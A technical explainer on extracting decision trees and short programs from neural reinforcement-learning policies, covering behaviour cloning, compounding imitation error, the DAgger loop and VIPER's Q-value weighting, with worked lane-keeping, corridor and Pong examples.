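# On-policy querying when distilling neural policies into decision trees and programs

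## Neural policies, extracted policies and the two uses of an extraction

Policy extraction means fitting a small decision tree or a short program to a trained neural network that controls something, so that the tree or program takes the same actions as the network. Researchers do this because a person can read a small tree and a solver can check it, which is rarely practical for the network itself. The fitting needs examples of situations, each paired with the action the network would take. These can come from a record of the network at work. On-policy querying instead puts the partly fitted tree or program in control and queries the network for its action in the situations that come up.

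These networks are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. At each time step the controller observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then returns a number called the reward and moves to a new state. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, a pole is hinged on a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) gives a reward of 1 for every step. An episode, which is one run from start to finish, ends there when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 200 steps have passed. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in a full episode, here 200. The return is the total reward a policy collects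 in an episode, so a perfect controller in this setup has a return of 200.

A policy is a rule that maps the current state to an action. Sometimes the controller sees only part of the state, and one observation is not enough to choose an action. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define a policy more broadly, as a function from the history of observations and actions to the next action.

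Each policy has its own state distribution: how often each state comes up when that policy is in charge. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, build it up one step at a time. At step 0 all the probability sits on the initial state. After that,

d_t(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′, π(s′), s) · d_{t−1}(s′),

where π is the policy, P(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a leads from state s′ to state s, and the sum runs over every state the system could have been in one step earlier. Averaging d_t over the T steps gives the state distribution. The policy sits inside the sum, so a change of action in a single state can alter the frequency of every state that comes after it. A good cart-pole policy spends nearly all its time close to upright. A slightly sluggish one meets steep angles that the good policy never sees.

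A neural policy computes its action with a neural network. Depending on the training algorithm, the network outputs a probability for each action or an estimate of the future reward each action would bring. Training adjusts the network's weights until the return is high, which may produce an excellent controller that nobody can interpret. Even a modest network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons has 65,536 weights between those two layers alone, and no single weight is meaningful by itself. In policy extraction, this trained network is the oracle, the policy to imitate, which can be queried for its action in any state.

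### Trees and programs as policies

A decision tree selects an action through yes-or-no tests. Each internal node compares one state variable with a threshold, and each leaf holds an action. For a version of cart-pole in which the cart must also move to the right, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with one test and two leaves that achieved the full return of 200.

The standard way to grow a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published in 1984. Its input is a list of states, each labelled with the oracle's action. CART begins with all of them in one group, tries every variable and every threshold, and picks the test that leaves the two resulting groups as pure as possible. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index,

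G = 1 − Σ p_l²,

where p_l is the share of the group that carries label l. Take 100 cart-pole states, half labelled "left" and half "right". Then G = 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. Suppose some test sends 40 "left" states and 10 "right" states to one side, and the other 10 and 40 to the other. Each side now has G = 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. If no other test does better, CART keeps this one and repeats the search inside each group, until the groups are pure or the tree hits a size limit set by the user. The procedure is greedy. It never goes back to reconsider an earlier split, so the finished tree need not be the best tree of its size.

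A programmatic policy is a policy written as a short program in a restricted language. Verma and colleagues fix the language in advance and narrow it with what they call a sketch, a grammar of the operations that a program for the task may use. Such a program can, for instance, add up a sensor's last few readings, which is beyond a tree that looks only at the current state. It can also be very plain. Vasic and colleagues extracted a cart-pole policy that fits in three lines:

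```
if 2.18*position + 7.22*velocity + 20.64*angle + 25.33*angular_velocity > -1
then push right
else push left
```

Anyone can work through this by hand. With the cart at rest in the centre and the pole upright, the sum is 0, which is above −1, so the policy pushes the cart right. If the pole leans 0.1 radians to the left, the sum is about −2.1, so the policy pushes the cart left, back under the pole.

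A policy written as a tree or a program can still be hard to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) converted trees, linear rules and small networks into plain Python, then estimated reading effort from the time it takes to compute one action and the size of the code. Trees took less time than networks, since computing an action follows a single path from the root to a leaf, but a compact network could have smaller code than a tree.

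### What a query requires, and what it costs

A query is a request for the oracle's action in a chosen state, so it requires a network that can be called on any input. On-policy querying also requires a simulator, because the states of interest are the ones the extracted policy reaches when it is in control. Verma and colleagues explicitly assume that they can simulate the environment under any policy and sample what would happen. A log of the network's past decisions is not enough, because it has no entries for situations the network never encountered. The real system is usually a poor substitute for a simulator, because the extracted policy's mistakes could do real damage, for example if a half-fitted tree were running a power grid.

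The oracle and the extracted policy can take different inputs. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used an oracle network that takes screen images and extracted a tree that tests a handful of variables, such as the ball's position and velocity. This works as long as both kinds of input are available for the same moment.

On-policy querying comes from the wider field of imitation learning, where the oracle is often a person and the effort of labelling is a serious constraint. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the expert effort of labelling every state as substantial, and covers methods designed largely to request fewer labels. According to *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), giving corrections in real time can be impractical for humans. For one experiment in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a single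 annotator manually marked where each of 1,500 failed episodes had started to go wrong, even though a scripted expert supplied the corrective actions.

When the oracle is a trained policy, labelling takes only a little computing time. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) trained a robot system on 111,555 labels, all from a teacher policy. A person labelling one state per second without a break would need 31 hours to produce that many. Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to ready-made networks from a public collection, using 50,000 or 100,000 labelled states per fit, which implies at least about two billion labels.

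Labels that are easy to obtain can still be bad. A network produces an output for any input, including states far from anything in its training, and the output may not indicate that it is less reliable there.

### Agreement and return

Action agreement is the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, in which the extracted policy π̂ and the oracle π* choose the same action. Over a set S of sampled states it is

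(1/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} 1[π̂(s) = π*(s)],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Many papers call this fidelity. The words "drawn from a stated distribution" matter, since a tree may match the network almost everywhere the network goes and much less often in places where only the tree ends up. Return makes no reference to the oracle's choices at all. It measures what the extracted policy achieves when it is in charge, though authors often quote it as a percentage of the oracle's return.

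A policy can score high on agreement with the network and low on return, or the reverse. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a network on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and fitted a decision tree and a logistic regression to its decisions. The tree matched the network in 78.0% of states but collected only 45.6% of its return. The logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the state variables, matched it in 73.0% of states and collected 198.4% of its return. The network was one of the weaker ones in the experiment, so doubling its return is less impressive than it sounds, but the regression still collected far more than the tree despite copying the network less faithfully. *ReShap* concludes that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary diagnostic.

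Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme hypothetical case in which an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door near the left end leads to a reward of T, and the right end holds a reward of T − α, with α between 0 and 1. The oracle goes left and takes the door. A policy that always goes left matches the oracle until it reaches the door, but then walks past it and earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees with the oracle in every state along its way except the last, yet earns only α less. Agreement counts all states equally, even though one wrong action at the door loses more reward than wrong actions all along the rest of the corridor.

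### Replacing the network, or standing in for it

How much the gap between agreement and return matters depends on what the extracted policy is for. In replacement, engineers deploy the tree or program and discard the network. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) tested this on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 transmission lines. The network chose among 219 switching actions, which redirect power when lines come close to their limits, and the tree extracted from it had 199 nodes. The tree agreed with the network's top choice in 78.3% of test states, almost the same rate as the LunarLander tree that lost more than half the return, but it earned 23.3% more reward than the network on average over 100 held-out episodes. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks of simulated time in 59 of those episodes, against 37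 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the network's training was incomplete and that it still picked somewhat at random among actions it rated about equally, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state.

When the tree replaces the network, this kind of disagreement is not a fault, because only the tree's own behavior matters. Anything proved about the tree holds for the controller that actually runs. Bastani and colleagues intended VIPER, their extraction method, for this use. Speed can also be a reason to replace a network. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019), trees replaced networks in video streaming and traffic control, lost less than 2% in performance, and cut the time per decision by a factor of 26.8.

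In the stand-in use, the network stays deployed, and people read or verify the tree in its place. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for targets on a grid. They considered direct verification of the networks intractable, so they used CART to fit a tree for each drone, with 97.9% agreement in a team of five. They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a tool that computes the probability of events in systems that involve chance. PRISM computed a collision probability of 0.3%, within their limit of 1%. As Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge, that figure applies to a model built from the trees, while the networks would fly the drones. Property transfer is the question of whether a property proved of the extracted policy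 also holds for the oracle, and it arises only because the network stays deployed.

Other extracted policies are meant for people to read. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) proposes using trees to explain a ship-docking network's actions while it operates. The tree had 681 leaves, and a companion paper, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022), reports that this is too many for a person to follow as a whole, though parts of the tree remain readable. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, use trees to explain networks that manage a building's battery, and Qian and colleagues use a language model to put their extracted policies into prose. Vasic and colleagues mention a mixed arrangement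 in which an extracted program acts as a shield, sharing control with the network so that the two together meet a safety guarantee.

A tree can work well as a replacement for the network but still be a poor stand-in for studying it, and this is probably true of the power-grid tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured which inputs mattered most to each policy, and found that the network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on which elements were connected to which busbar. An engineer who studied the tree to learn what the network responds to would likely be misled.

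The two uses also require accuracy in different states. A replacement must act well in the states it reaches itself, which is where on-policy querying collects labels. A stand-in must match the network in the states the network reaches, and an ordinary record of the network's behaviour already contains the labels for those states.

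## How imitation errors compound, and how the DAgger loop corrects them

Behaviour cloning fits the extracted policy to a record of the oracle at work and to nothing else. The aim is the policy

π̂ = argmin_{π∈Π} E_{s∼d_π*}[ℓ(s, π)],

where Π is the set of allowed trees or programs and d_π* is the state distribution of the oracle π*. The loss ℓ(s, π) is 1 when π and the oracle choose different actions in state s, and 0 when they agree. This is ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that the examples a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. A program that sorts photographs can satisfy that assumption, since its answers have no effect on which photograph comes next. A controller's actions do affect which state comes next, so a cloned tree can end up in states that are rare or absent in the record. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025)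 uses the standard name for this mismatch, covariate shift.

Pomerleau encountered this problem early, on real roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van after about five minutes of training on a person's driving. Because the person keeps to the middle of the road, the training data contain no examples of steering back from the side. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to create 14 extra views, as if the van stood elsewhere on the road, and calculated the right steering for each. Few control problems allow the correct action to be calculated from simple geometry in this way.

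An invented lane-keeping task illustrates how imitation errors affect a decision tree. The state consists of the car's offset, in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and its heading, in degrees to the right of the road's direction. Each degree of heading moves the car 0.1 m sideways per step, and the car leaves the lane at an offset of 1 m on either side. Gusts of wind occasionally turn the car. The controller can go straight or correct to the left or right. A correction lines the car up with the road and moves it up to 0.2 m towards the centre. The network corrects to the left when the heading exceeds 0.3° or the offset exceeds 0.1 m, and to the right when the heading is below −0.3° or the offset is below −0.1 m.

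Suppose the record is one drive of 200 steps. In 190 of them the car points straight ahead and the network goes straight. Five gusts turn the car 1° to the right and five turn it 1° to the left, and the network corrects each at once, so the offset is 0 in every row. CART places a threshold halfway between the nearest recorded values on either side, which gives this tree:

```
if heading > 0.5: left
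else if heading < -0.5: right
else: straight
```

The tree matches the network in all 200 rows, but it has no test on the offset because the offset never varied. When the tree drives, a weaker gust turns the car 0.4° to the right. The network would correct this, but the tree goes straight. The car drifts 4 cm further right at every step, through offsets for which the tree has no data, and leaves the lane after 25 steps. If gusts of this strength come once in 100 steps, a recorded drive of 200 steps still has a 13% chance of containing none.

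Recording more of the same driving does not necessarily help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cloned a planning program that plays Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumps over obstacles from some distance away, so the recordings never show how to get free when Mario is standing against one. The cloned controller often got stuck there. Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, met the same difficulty with a tree extracted from a network that schedules jobs on a supercomputer. The tree's estimates differ slightly from the network's, so at some point it starts a different job than the network would. The resulting queue may not resemble any in the training data, and the tree's choices from then on are unpredictable.

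### The T²ε bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Their bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over an episode, and J(π*) is the same for the oracle. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so J lies between 0 and the horizon T. ε is the probability of a mistake in the states the oracle visits, which is one minus the action agreement there.

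Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal argument for the square. Let ε_t be the probability of a mistake at step t, and suppose that a policy which makes a mistake is lost from then on, paying 1 for every remaining step. A mistake at the first step costs T, one at the second step costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected extra cost is at most

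Tε_1 + (T − 1)ε_2 + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_T) = T · Tε.

The last step holds because ε is the average of the ε_t. There are two factors of T because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can ruin up to T steps.

With T = 200 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 200² × 0.01 = 400, but a 200-step episode cannot cost more than 200. The bound is too high because it counts up to 200 lost steps for each of the two mistakes expected per episode, although no step can be lost twice. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore use the smaller of T and T²ε. At this horizon, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005, which means agreement above 99.5%, so the 97.9% that the drone trees reached would not be enough.

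A direct calculation gives a more useful figure. Suppose the imitator has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and its first mistake loses that step and every later one. Step t is then lost if a mistake has happened at or before it, which has probability 1 − 0.99^t. The expected number of lost steps is

Σ_{t=1}^{200} (1 − 0.99^t) = 200 − 0.99 · (1 − 0.99^200)/0.01 ≈ 114.

If the imitator instead recovers from each mistake immediately, it loses only Tε = 2 steps. A test on recorded data would not distinguish the two policies, since both agree with the oracle in 99% of the states the oracle visits. The lane-keeping tree is close to the case without recovery, except that the car takes 25 steps to leave the lane after a mistake.

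The growth with T is easier to see at a lower error rate. With ε = 0.001, the policy that never recovers loses about 19 steps of 200 and about 71 steps of 400, so doubling the episode length nearly quadruples the loss.

The loss can reach the full T²ε if the mistakes fall where a single one affects the rest of the episode. The lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* give an example with three states. In the starting state, one action leads to a state that gives a reward at every step, and the other leads to a state that gives none. The slides use discounted rewards, but the example also works with a fixed horizon of 200 steps. The oracle faces the choice once per episode, so the starting state makes up one in 200 of the states it visits. An imitator can choose wrongly there in 20% of episodes, match the oracle everywhere else, and still have ε = 0.2/200 = 0.001. Its expected loss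 is about 0.2 × 200 = 40 steps of reward, which is T²ε.

A milder case, due to Kääriäinen, appears in a footnote by Ross and colleagues. A model predicts a sequence one item at a time from the previous item, which is always correct in training but is the model's own output in use. The formula for the expected number of errors matches a process in which each mistake flips all later outputs until another mistake flips them back. For T = 200 and ε = 0.01, it gives about 76 wrong outputs. All of these are worst cases, and later work has partly revised the argument against cloning.

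### Letting the imitator drive

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) argues against trying to avoid the mismatch by querying the oracle in states from all over the state space, because there are too many possible inputs and perhaps no policy in the allowed class can handle them all. The second reason is particularly strong for small trees. If a ten-leaf tree must also cover a car standing sideways across the road, it has fewer leaves left for ordinary driving.

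In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that collect data with the imitator at least partly in control. Forward training fits a separate policy for each time step, training each one on the states that the earlier policies lead to. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will meet, which stops errors from compounding, but a 200-step task would need 200 trees. SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the oracle choosing every action and, in each round, shifts some of the probability of acting to a newly fitted policy. The final controller picks at random among all of these policies at every step, including the poor early ones. Neither method suits someone who wants one small tree to read or verify.

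DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced a year later, returns a single deterministic policy. With a tree as the imitator, the algorithm is:

```
1  D = empty dataset
2  for round i = 1 to N:
3      controller = oracle with probability β_i at each step,
                    otherwise the current tree
4      run the controller and list the states it visits
5      D_i = those states, each paired with the oracle's action
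6      D = D and D_i together
7      fit a new tree to D
8  return the tree that does best in validation
```

In the first round β_1 is usually 1, so the oracle chooses every action and no starting tree is needed. Line 7 then produces the same tree that behaviour cloning would. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the algorithm this way, starting from a cloned policy.

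From the second round on, line 4 puts the current tree in control, and line 5 stores the oracle's actions instead of the tree's. Together, these two lines implement on-policy querying. Bagnell stresses that the oracle's action is added to the dataset but not carried out. If it were, the car would return to the centre after the first slip, and the dataset would never include the states that follow an uncorrected slip.

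Line 6 adds the new rows to the earlier ones, and line 7 reruns CART from scratch on the full set. Li and colleagues ran five such rounds for the supercomputer scheduler. In each round, the tree replayed the same log of submitted jobs, and the network then estimated future reward for the states that came up.

Line 8 is needed because the last tree may not be the best. Bagnell considers the last policy the simplest choice and often good enough, but validation is probably worthwhile with CART, because a few new rows can change a test near the root and therefore the whole subtree below it. As in the corridor example, agreement can be a poor basis for choosing. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a road beside a cliff. If the imitator drives off the edge at once, the expert just goes straight from then on, which is very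 easy to match. A tree that does this could have excellent agreement in the states it visits, but its low return would reveal the failure.

### Two more rounds on the lane-keeping task

Round 1 produces the tree fitted to the recorded drive. Suppose β is 0 and each later round is a single drive that ends when the car leaves the lane. The table shows every row that enters the dataset.

| Round | In control | Offset (m) | Heading (°) | Network's action | Rows |
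|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | network | 0 | 0 | straight | 190 |
| 1 | network | 0 | 1 | left | 5 |
| 1 | network | 0 | −1 | right | 5 |
| 2 | first tree | 0 | 0 | straight | 40 |
| 2 | first tree | 0 to 0.96 | 0.4 | left | 25 |
| 3 | second tree | 0 | 0 | straight | 30 |
| 3 | second tree | 0 to 0.10 | 0.1 | straight | 11 |
| 3 | second tree | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.1 | left | 89 |

In round 2 the first tree drives without trouble for 40 steps. Then the 0.4° gust comes, and the car drifts out of the lane over the next 25. The network's action in all 25 of those states is to correct to the left. CART can account for the new rows without testing the offset at all, since a heading of 0.4° always goes with "left" and a heading of 0° always goes with "straight". It only moves a threshold, from 0.5° to 0.2°:

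```
if heading > 0.2: left
else if heading < -0.5: right
else: straight
```

This second tree handles the gust that defeated the first one. In round 3 a still weaker gust turns the car by 0.1°, and the car drifts right by 1 cm per step. For the first 11 states the network would go straight too, so the tree is making no mistake. Once the offset passes 0.1 m the network would correct, but the tree continues straight and the car leaves the lane after 100 steps. The dataset now contains rows with the same heading and different actions, and only the offset separates them. CART run on all 395 rows gives:

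```
if offset > 0.105: left
else if heading > 0.25: left
else if heading < -0.5: right
else: straight
```

When this third tree drives, the car drifts about 11 cm to the right, then the tree corrects the drift and the car stays in its lane. The rows that made this correction possible come from states the network never reaches when it drives. They also could not have come from round 2, because the first tree left the lane too early to reach those states.

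A gust of 0.4° to the left would still carry the car out on that side, because no row so far gives the correct action there. Further rounds would add such rows after the tree failed that way, or sooner if each round included several drives.

### Why the old rows stay

If CART had received only the 130 rows from round 3, it would have returned a tree with a single test that steers left if the offset exceeds 0.105 m and straight otherwise. The network labeled no row in that drive "right", so the tree could not steer right. A gust of 1° to the left, which even the first tree handled, would put the car off the road in ten steps. The next drive would probably expose this failure, but a tree fitted only to that drive might lose the test on the right-hand side.

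Pomerleau saw the same danger in ALVINN, his driving network. If it trained only on the latest images, a long straight stretch near the end of training would make it forget how to take curves. ALVINN therefore trained on a buffer of 200 examples, and each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so a straight road could not remove all the examples of curves. DAgger keeps every example. Ross and Bagnell argued in 2014 that fitting all previous data also makes the method stable from one round to the next, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total than the one before.

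Keeping all the data from earlier rounds can hurt a small tree. The 89 rows from round 3 with an offset above 0.1 m remain in the dataset, although the third tree corrects the car before it reaches most of those states. They do no harm here because one leaf covers them all. In a harder task, CART may use some of its limited number of leaves on states that only the early, bad trees visited.

### How much the oracle should drive

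The mixing parameter β_i is meant to reduce this waste. *DropoutDAgger* (2017) describes β_i as the probability, at each time step of round i, that the oracle's action is executed. The dataset stores the oracle's action as the label either way. A common schedule is β_i = p^(i−1) for some p between 0 and 1, so the oracle chooses every executed action in round 1 and a shrinking share afterwards. Ross and colleagues require only that the average of the β_i goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The simplest such schedule sets β_1 = 1 and every later β_i to 0, and they report that it often performs best in practice.

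This is probably because any help from the oracle changes which states come up. In round 2 of the lane-keeping task, the car reached the edge because the tree was in control for 25 steps in a row. With β = 0.5, the chance of that is about one in 33 million, so the dataset would contain many states a few centimetres off the centre and almost none near the edge, even though the finished tree has to drive without help.

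Ross and colleagues measure this effect by adding up, over all states, the differences in probability between the state distribution of the mixed controller and that of the imitator alone. They prove that the total is at most 2Tβ_i. Since the total can never exceed 2 anyway, this bound is informative only when β_i is below 1/T, or 0.005 for T = 200. β_i first falls below 0.005 in round 9 with p = 0.5 and in round 52 with p = 0.9. In their Mario experiment, which had 20 rounds, the imitator trained with p = 0.9 learned much more slowly and was still improving at the end.

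That experiment also provides the main exception. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, the controller travelled an average of 3,030 with p = 0.5, against 2,980 when the planner drove only in round 1. Ross and colleagues suggest that early controllers spent many steps stuck against the same obstacle, which filled the dataset with near-identical rows, and that an occasional action from the planner got Mario moving again. The difference is under 2%, and p = 0.5 was the best of nine values they tried, so this is weak evidence for mixing in general.

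Safety can be a better reason to mix when the imitator controls a physical machine. Even then, plain mixing is crude. *DropoutDAgger* points out that it executes the imitator's action with probability 1 − β_i no matter how dangerous that action is. When engineers extract a tree in a simulator, a crash does no damage and produces useful training data. Bastani and colleagues accordingly use the simplest schedule in VIPER, in which the network controls the system for the first batch and the latest tree alone controls it for every later batch.

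## Weighting states by the cost of a mistake: Q-DAgger and VIPER

DAgger changes which states enter the dataset but weights them all equally. A disagreement with the network counts as one error whether it ends the episode or makes no difference. CART places its tests where they best separate the rows, so a common situation in which the choice hardly matters gets a test before a rare one in which a wrong action is disastrous. The tree can still learn the rare case, but only after using nodes on more common ones. The harmless cases may also be the hardest to fit. When two actions are almost equally good, tiny errors in the network's estimates determine which one it picks, and a tree needs many thresholds to follow the resulting boundary.

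Bastani and colleagues found that DAgger produced much larger trees than necessary. Their remedy uses the network's own estimate of each action's value, which DAgger leaves out.

### The cost of one wrong action

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from state s onwards if the controller takes action a now and the network makes every later choice. V(s) is the return to expect if the network makes the current choice too. If a tree π takes over for just one step in state s, it loses

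ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

The loss is zero when the tree picks the network's action, and also when it picks a different action that is equally good. Because the loss depends on which wrong action the tree picks, Bastani and colleagues replace it with the worst case,

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

and charge w(s) for any disagreement in s. Q-DAgger is DAgger with these weights. It also replaces the plain count of disagreements with a convex function, which its performance theorem requires.

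Suppose the Q-values of the two available actions are 10 and 9.9 in one state, and 10 and 0 in another. The weights are 0.1 and 10, so the second state counts 100 times as much. The second state is critical, meaning that a wrong action there loses much of the future reward.

An invented dataset of 2,000 rows illustrates the effect on CART. The network goes straight in 1,800 rows and turns left in 200. Ten of the "left" rows are critical, with Q-values of 10 and 0, and all other rows have Q-values of 10 and 9.9. The tree has room for one test, which can isolate either the ten critical rows or the 190 ordinary "left" rows.

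| | Test isolates the 190 ordinary rows | Test isolates the 10 critical rows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 2,000 rows | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Gini index after the split, unweighted | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Gini index after the split, weighted | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Total cost of the remaining mistakes | 100 | 19 |

CART picks the test with the lower Gini index. Without weights, it isolates the 190 ordinary rows and misclassifies the ten critical ones. With weights, the critical rows make up a third of the data instead of half a percent, so CART isolates them. This tree disagrees with the network 19 times as often as the unweighted tree, but the total loss from its mistakes is about a fifth as large. An unweighted tree would need a second test to do as well. With 50 groups of harmless rows, each larger than the critical group, it might need 50 more tests.

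### The VIPER loop

VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction) is the version of Q-DAgger for decision trees. It adds one step to the DAgger loop, in line 6 below.

```
1  D = empty dataset; controller = network
2  for round i = 1 to N:
3      run the controller for M episodes and list the states it visits
4      pair each state with the network's action
5      add these rows to D
6      draw a new dataset D' from D, picking each row with
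       probability proportional to w(s)
7      fit a tree to D' with CART; controller = this tree
8  return the tree that does best in validation
```

The dataset D' is redrawn at random in every round, and a critical state may appear in it dozens of times while a harmless one may not appear at all. CART can be used unchanged because the number of errors on D' is, on average, proportional to the sum of weighted errors on D.

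Q-DAgger's theorem assumes a convex loss, which trees do not have, so Bastani and colleagues present VIPER as a heuristic. They also treat the Q-function as the same at every time step, although a mistake near the end of a fixed-length episode puts less reward at risk.

### Oracles without a Q-function

The oracle for Pong was a deep Q-network, which outputs Q-values directly. Networks trained by policy gradients output only action probabilities, so for these Bastani and colleagues set Q(s, a) = log π*(s, a), where π*(s, a) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s.

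The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the controller earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. As Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, set out, such a controller chooses actions with probability

π*(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)).

Taking logarithms gives log π* = Q minus a term that is the same for every action in the state, so the difference between two actions' log-probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values. If V(s) is the value of the network's preferred action, the weight is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the highest action probability to the lowest. For Q-values of 10 and 9.9, the formula gives probabilities of about 52.5% and 47.5%, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.1. For 10 and 0, it gives 99.995% and 0.005%, and the logarithm is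 10. Both results match the original weights.

Ordinary policy-gradient training may not produce probabilities of this kind. Without a bonus for randomness, it can keep raising the probability of an action that is only slightly better than the alternative. If that probability reaches 99.9% in the harmless state and 99.99% in the critical one, the weights are 6.9 and 9.2, so the critical state counts 1.3 times as much instead of 100 times. The substitute then measures the network's confidence, which can be high even when the choice hardly matters.

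### Adding up the losses

One-step losses would be of little use if they did not add up to the return that the tree actually forfeits. Lemma 2.1 of Bastani and colleagues proves that they do. Let ℓ(π) be the average loss per step over the states that π itself visits. Then

T · ℓ(π) = J(π) − J(π*),

where the cost J is now minus the return, so the right-hand side is the network's return minus the tree's.

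The proof is short. Q(s, a) is the reward in s plus the expected V of the next state. Over an episode with states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, the expected losses are therefore

[V(s_0) − R(s_0) − V(s_1)] + [V(s_1) − R(s_1) − V(s_2)] + …

Every V except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves V(s_0), the network's expected return, minus the rewards the tree collects. The sum is over states the tree visits, so trajectories recorded from the network are not enough to estimate it.

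The corridor example, in which the network goes left and takes the side door, shows how far this loss can differ from a count of disagreements. Suppose the corridor has 19 states, numbered −9 to 9, the agent starts at 0, and the horizon is 30. The door, at −8, is then worth 30, and the right end is worth 29.5 if α is 0.5.

The policy that always goes left loses all 30 in one step, when it passes the door. The policy that always goes right disagrees with the network nine times. The first eight disagreements lose nothing, because from each of those states the network could still turn round and reach the door in time. The ninth, the step into the right end, loses 0.5.

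| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in ten steps | 1 | 9 |
| Return (network: 30) | 0 | 29.5 |
| Sum of the losses ℓ | 30 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the weights w where they disagree | 30 | 270 |

The last row is a problem for VIPER. The corridor has a third action, "down", which takes the door at −8 and in any other state ends the episode with no reward. The worst available action therefore loses the full 30 in every state along the way, so all of these states have a weight of 30. Under these weights, the policy that earns nothing still scores nine times better than the one that earns nearly everything. The paper's result about the corridor holds for the exact loss ℓ, but VIPER trains on the upper bound w.

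The bound is exact with two actions, because there is only one wrong choice, but it can get looser as the number of actions grows. A power-grid controller with 219 switching actions probably has at least one terrible option in almost every state, so almost every state would look critical.

Li and colleagues similarly criticise VIPER for separating right actions from wrong ones without distinguishing how bad the wrong ones are. Their method, Dpic, penalises each action by V(s) − Q(s, a) and changes CART's splitting rule to use these penalties. Dpic needs a larger tree than behaviour cloning to fit the same data, so for small trees they add a fixed penalty for any disagreement. On cart-pole, with at most seven nodes, Dpic had an average return of 112.5 without the fixed penalty and 194.0 with it, compared with 167.8 for plain behaviour cloning.

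Counting disagreements can also exaggerate the harm they do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, extracted rule-based programs for a key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 reachable states, few enough to compute every value exactly. A worst-case bound based only on how often the program and the network disagreed was too loose to be informative. A bound that also accounted for how much better the network's action was in each state where they disagreed was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

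### Smaller trees for Pong

The main evidence for VIPER's weights comes from Atari Pong. The score is points won minus points lost over 21 rounds, and the network scored a perfect 21. Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER and plain DAgger with maximum tree depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | VIPER (nodes) | DAgger (nodes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 | 4 |
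| 20 | 127 | 3,459 | 27 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 | 10 |

The perfect tree came from 80 rounds of ten games each. Smaller trees are also faster to check. One robustness test took under 3 seconds per state on VIPER's perfect tree and 36 to 40 seconds on DAgger's.

Bastani and colleagues think the difference is likely due to greater accuracy in critical states. In Pong, the paddle can be almost anywhere while the ball flies towards the opponent, but an unweighted tree still uses nodes to copy movements that don't affect the score. Just before the ball arrives, a small error in the paddle's position loses the point.

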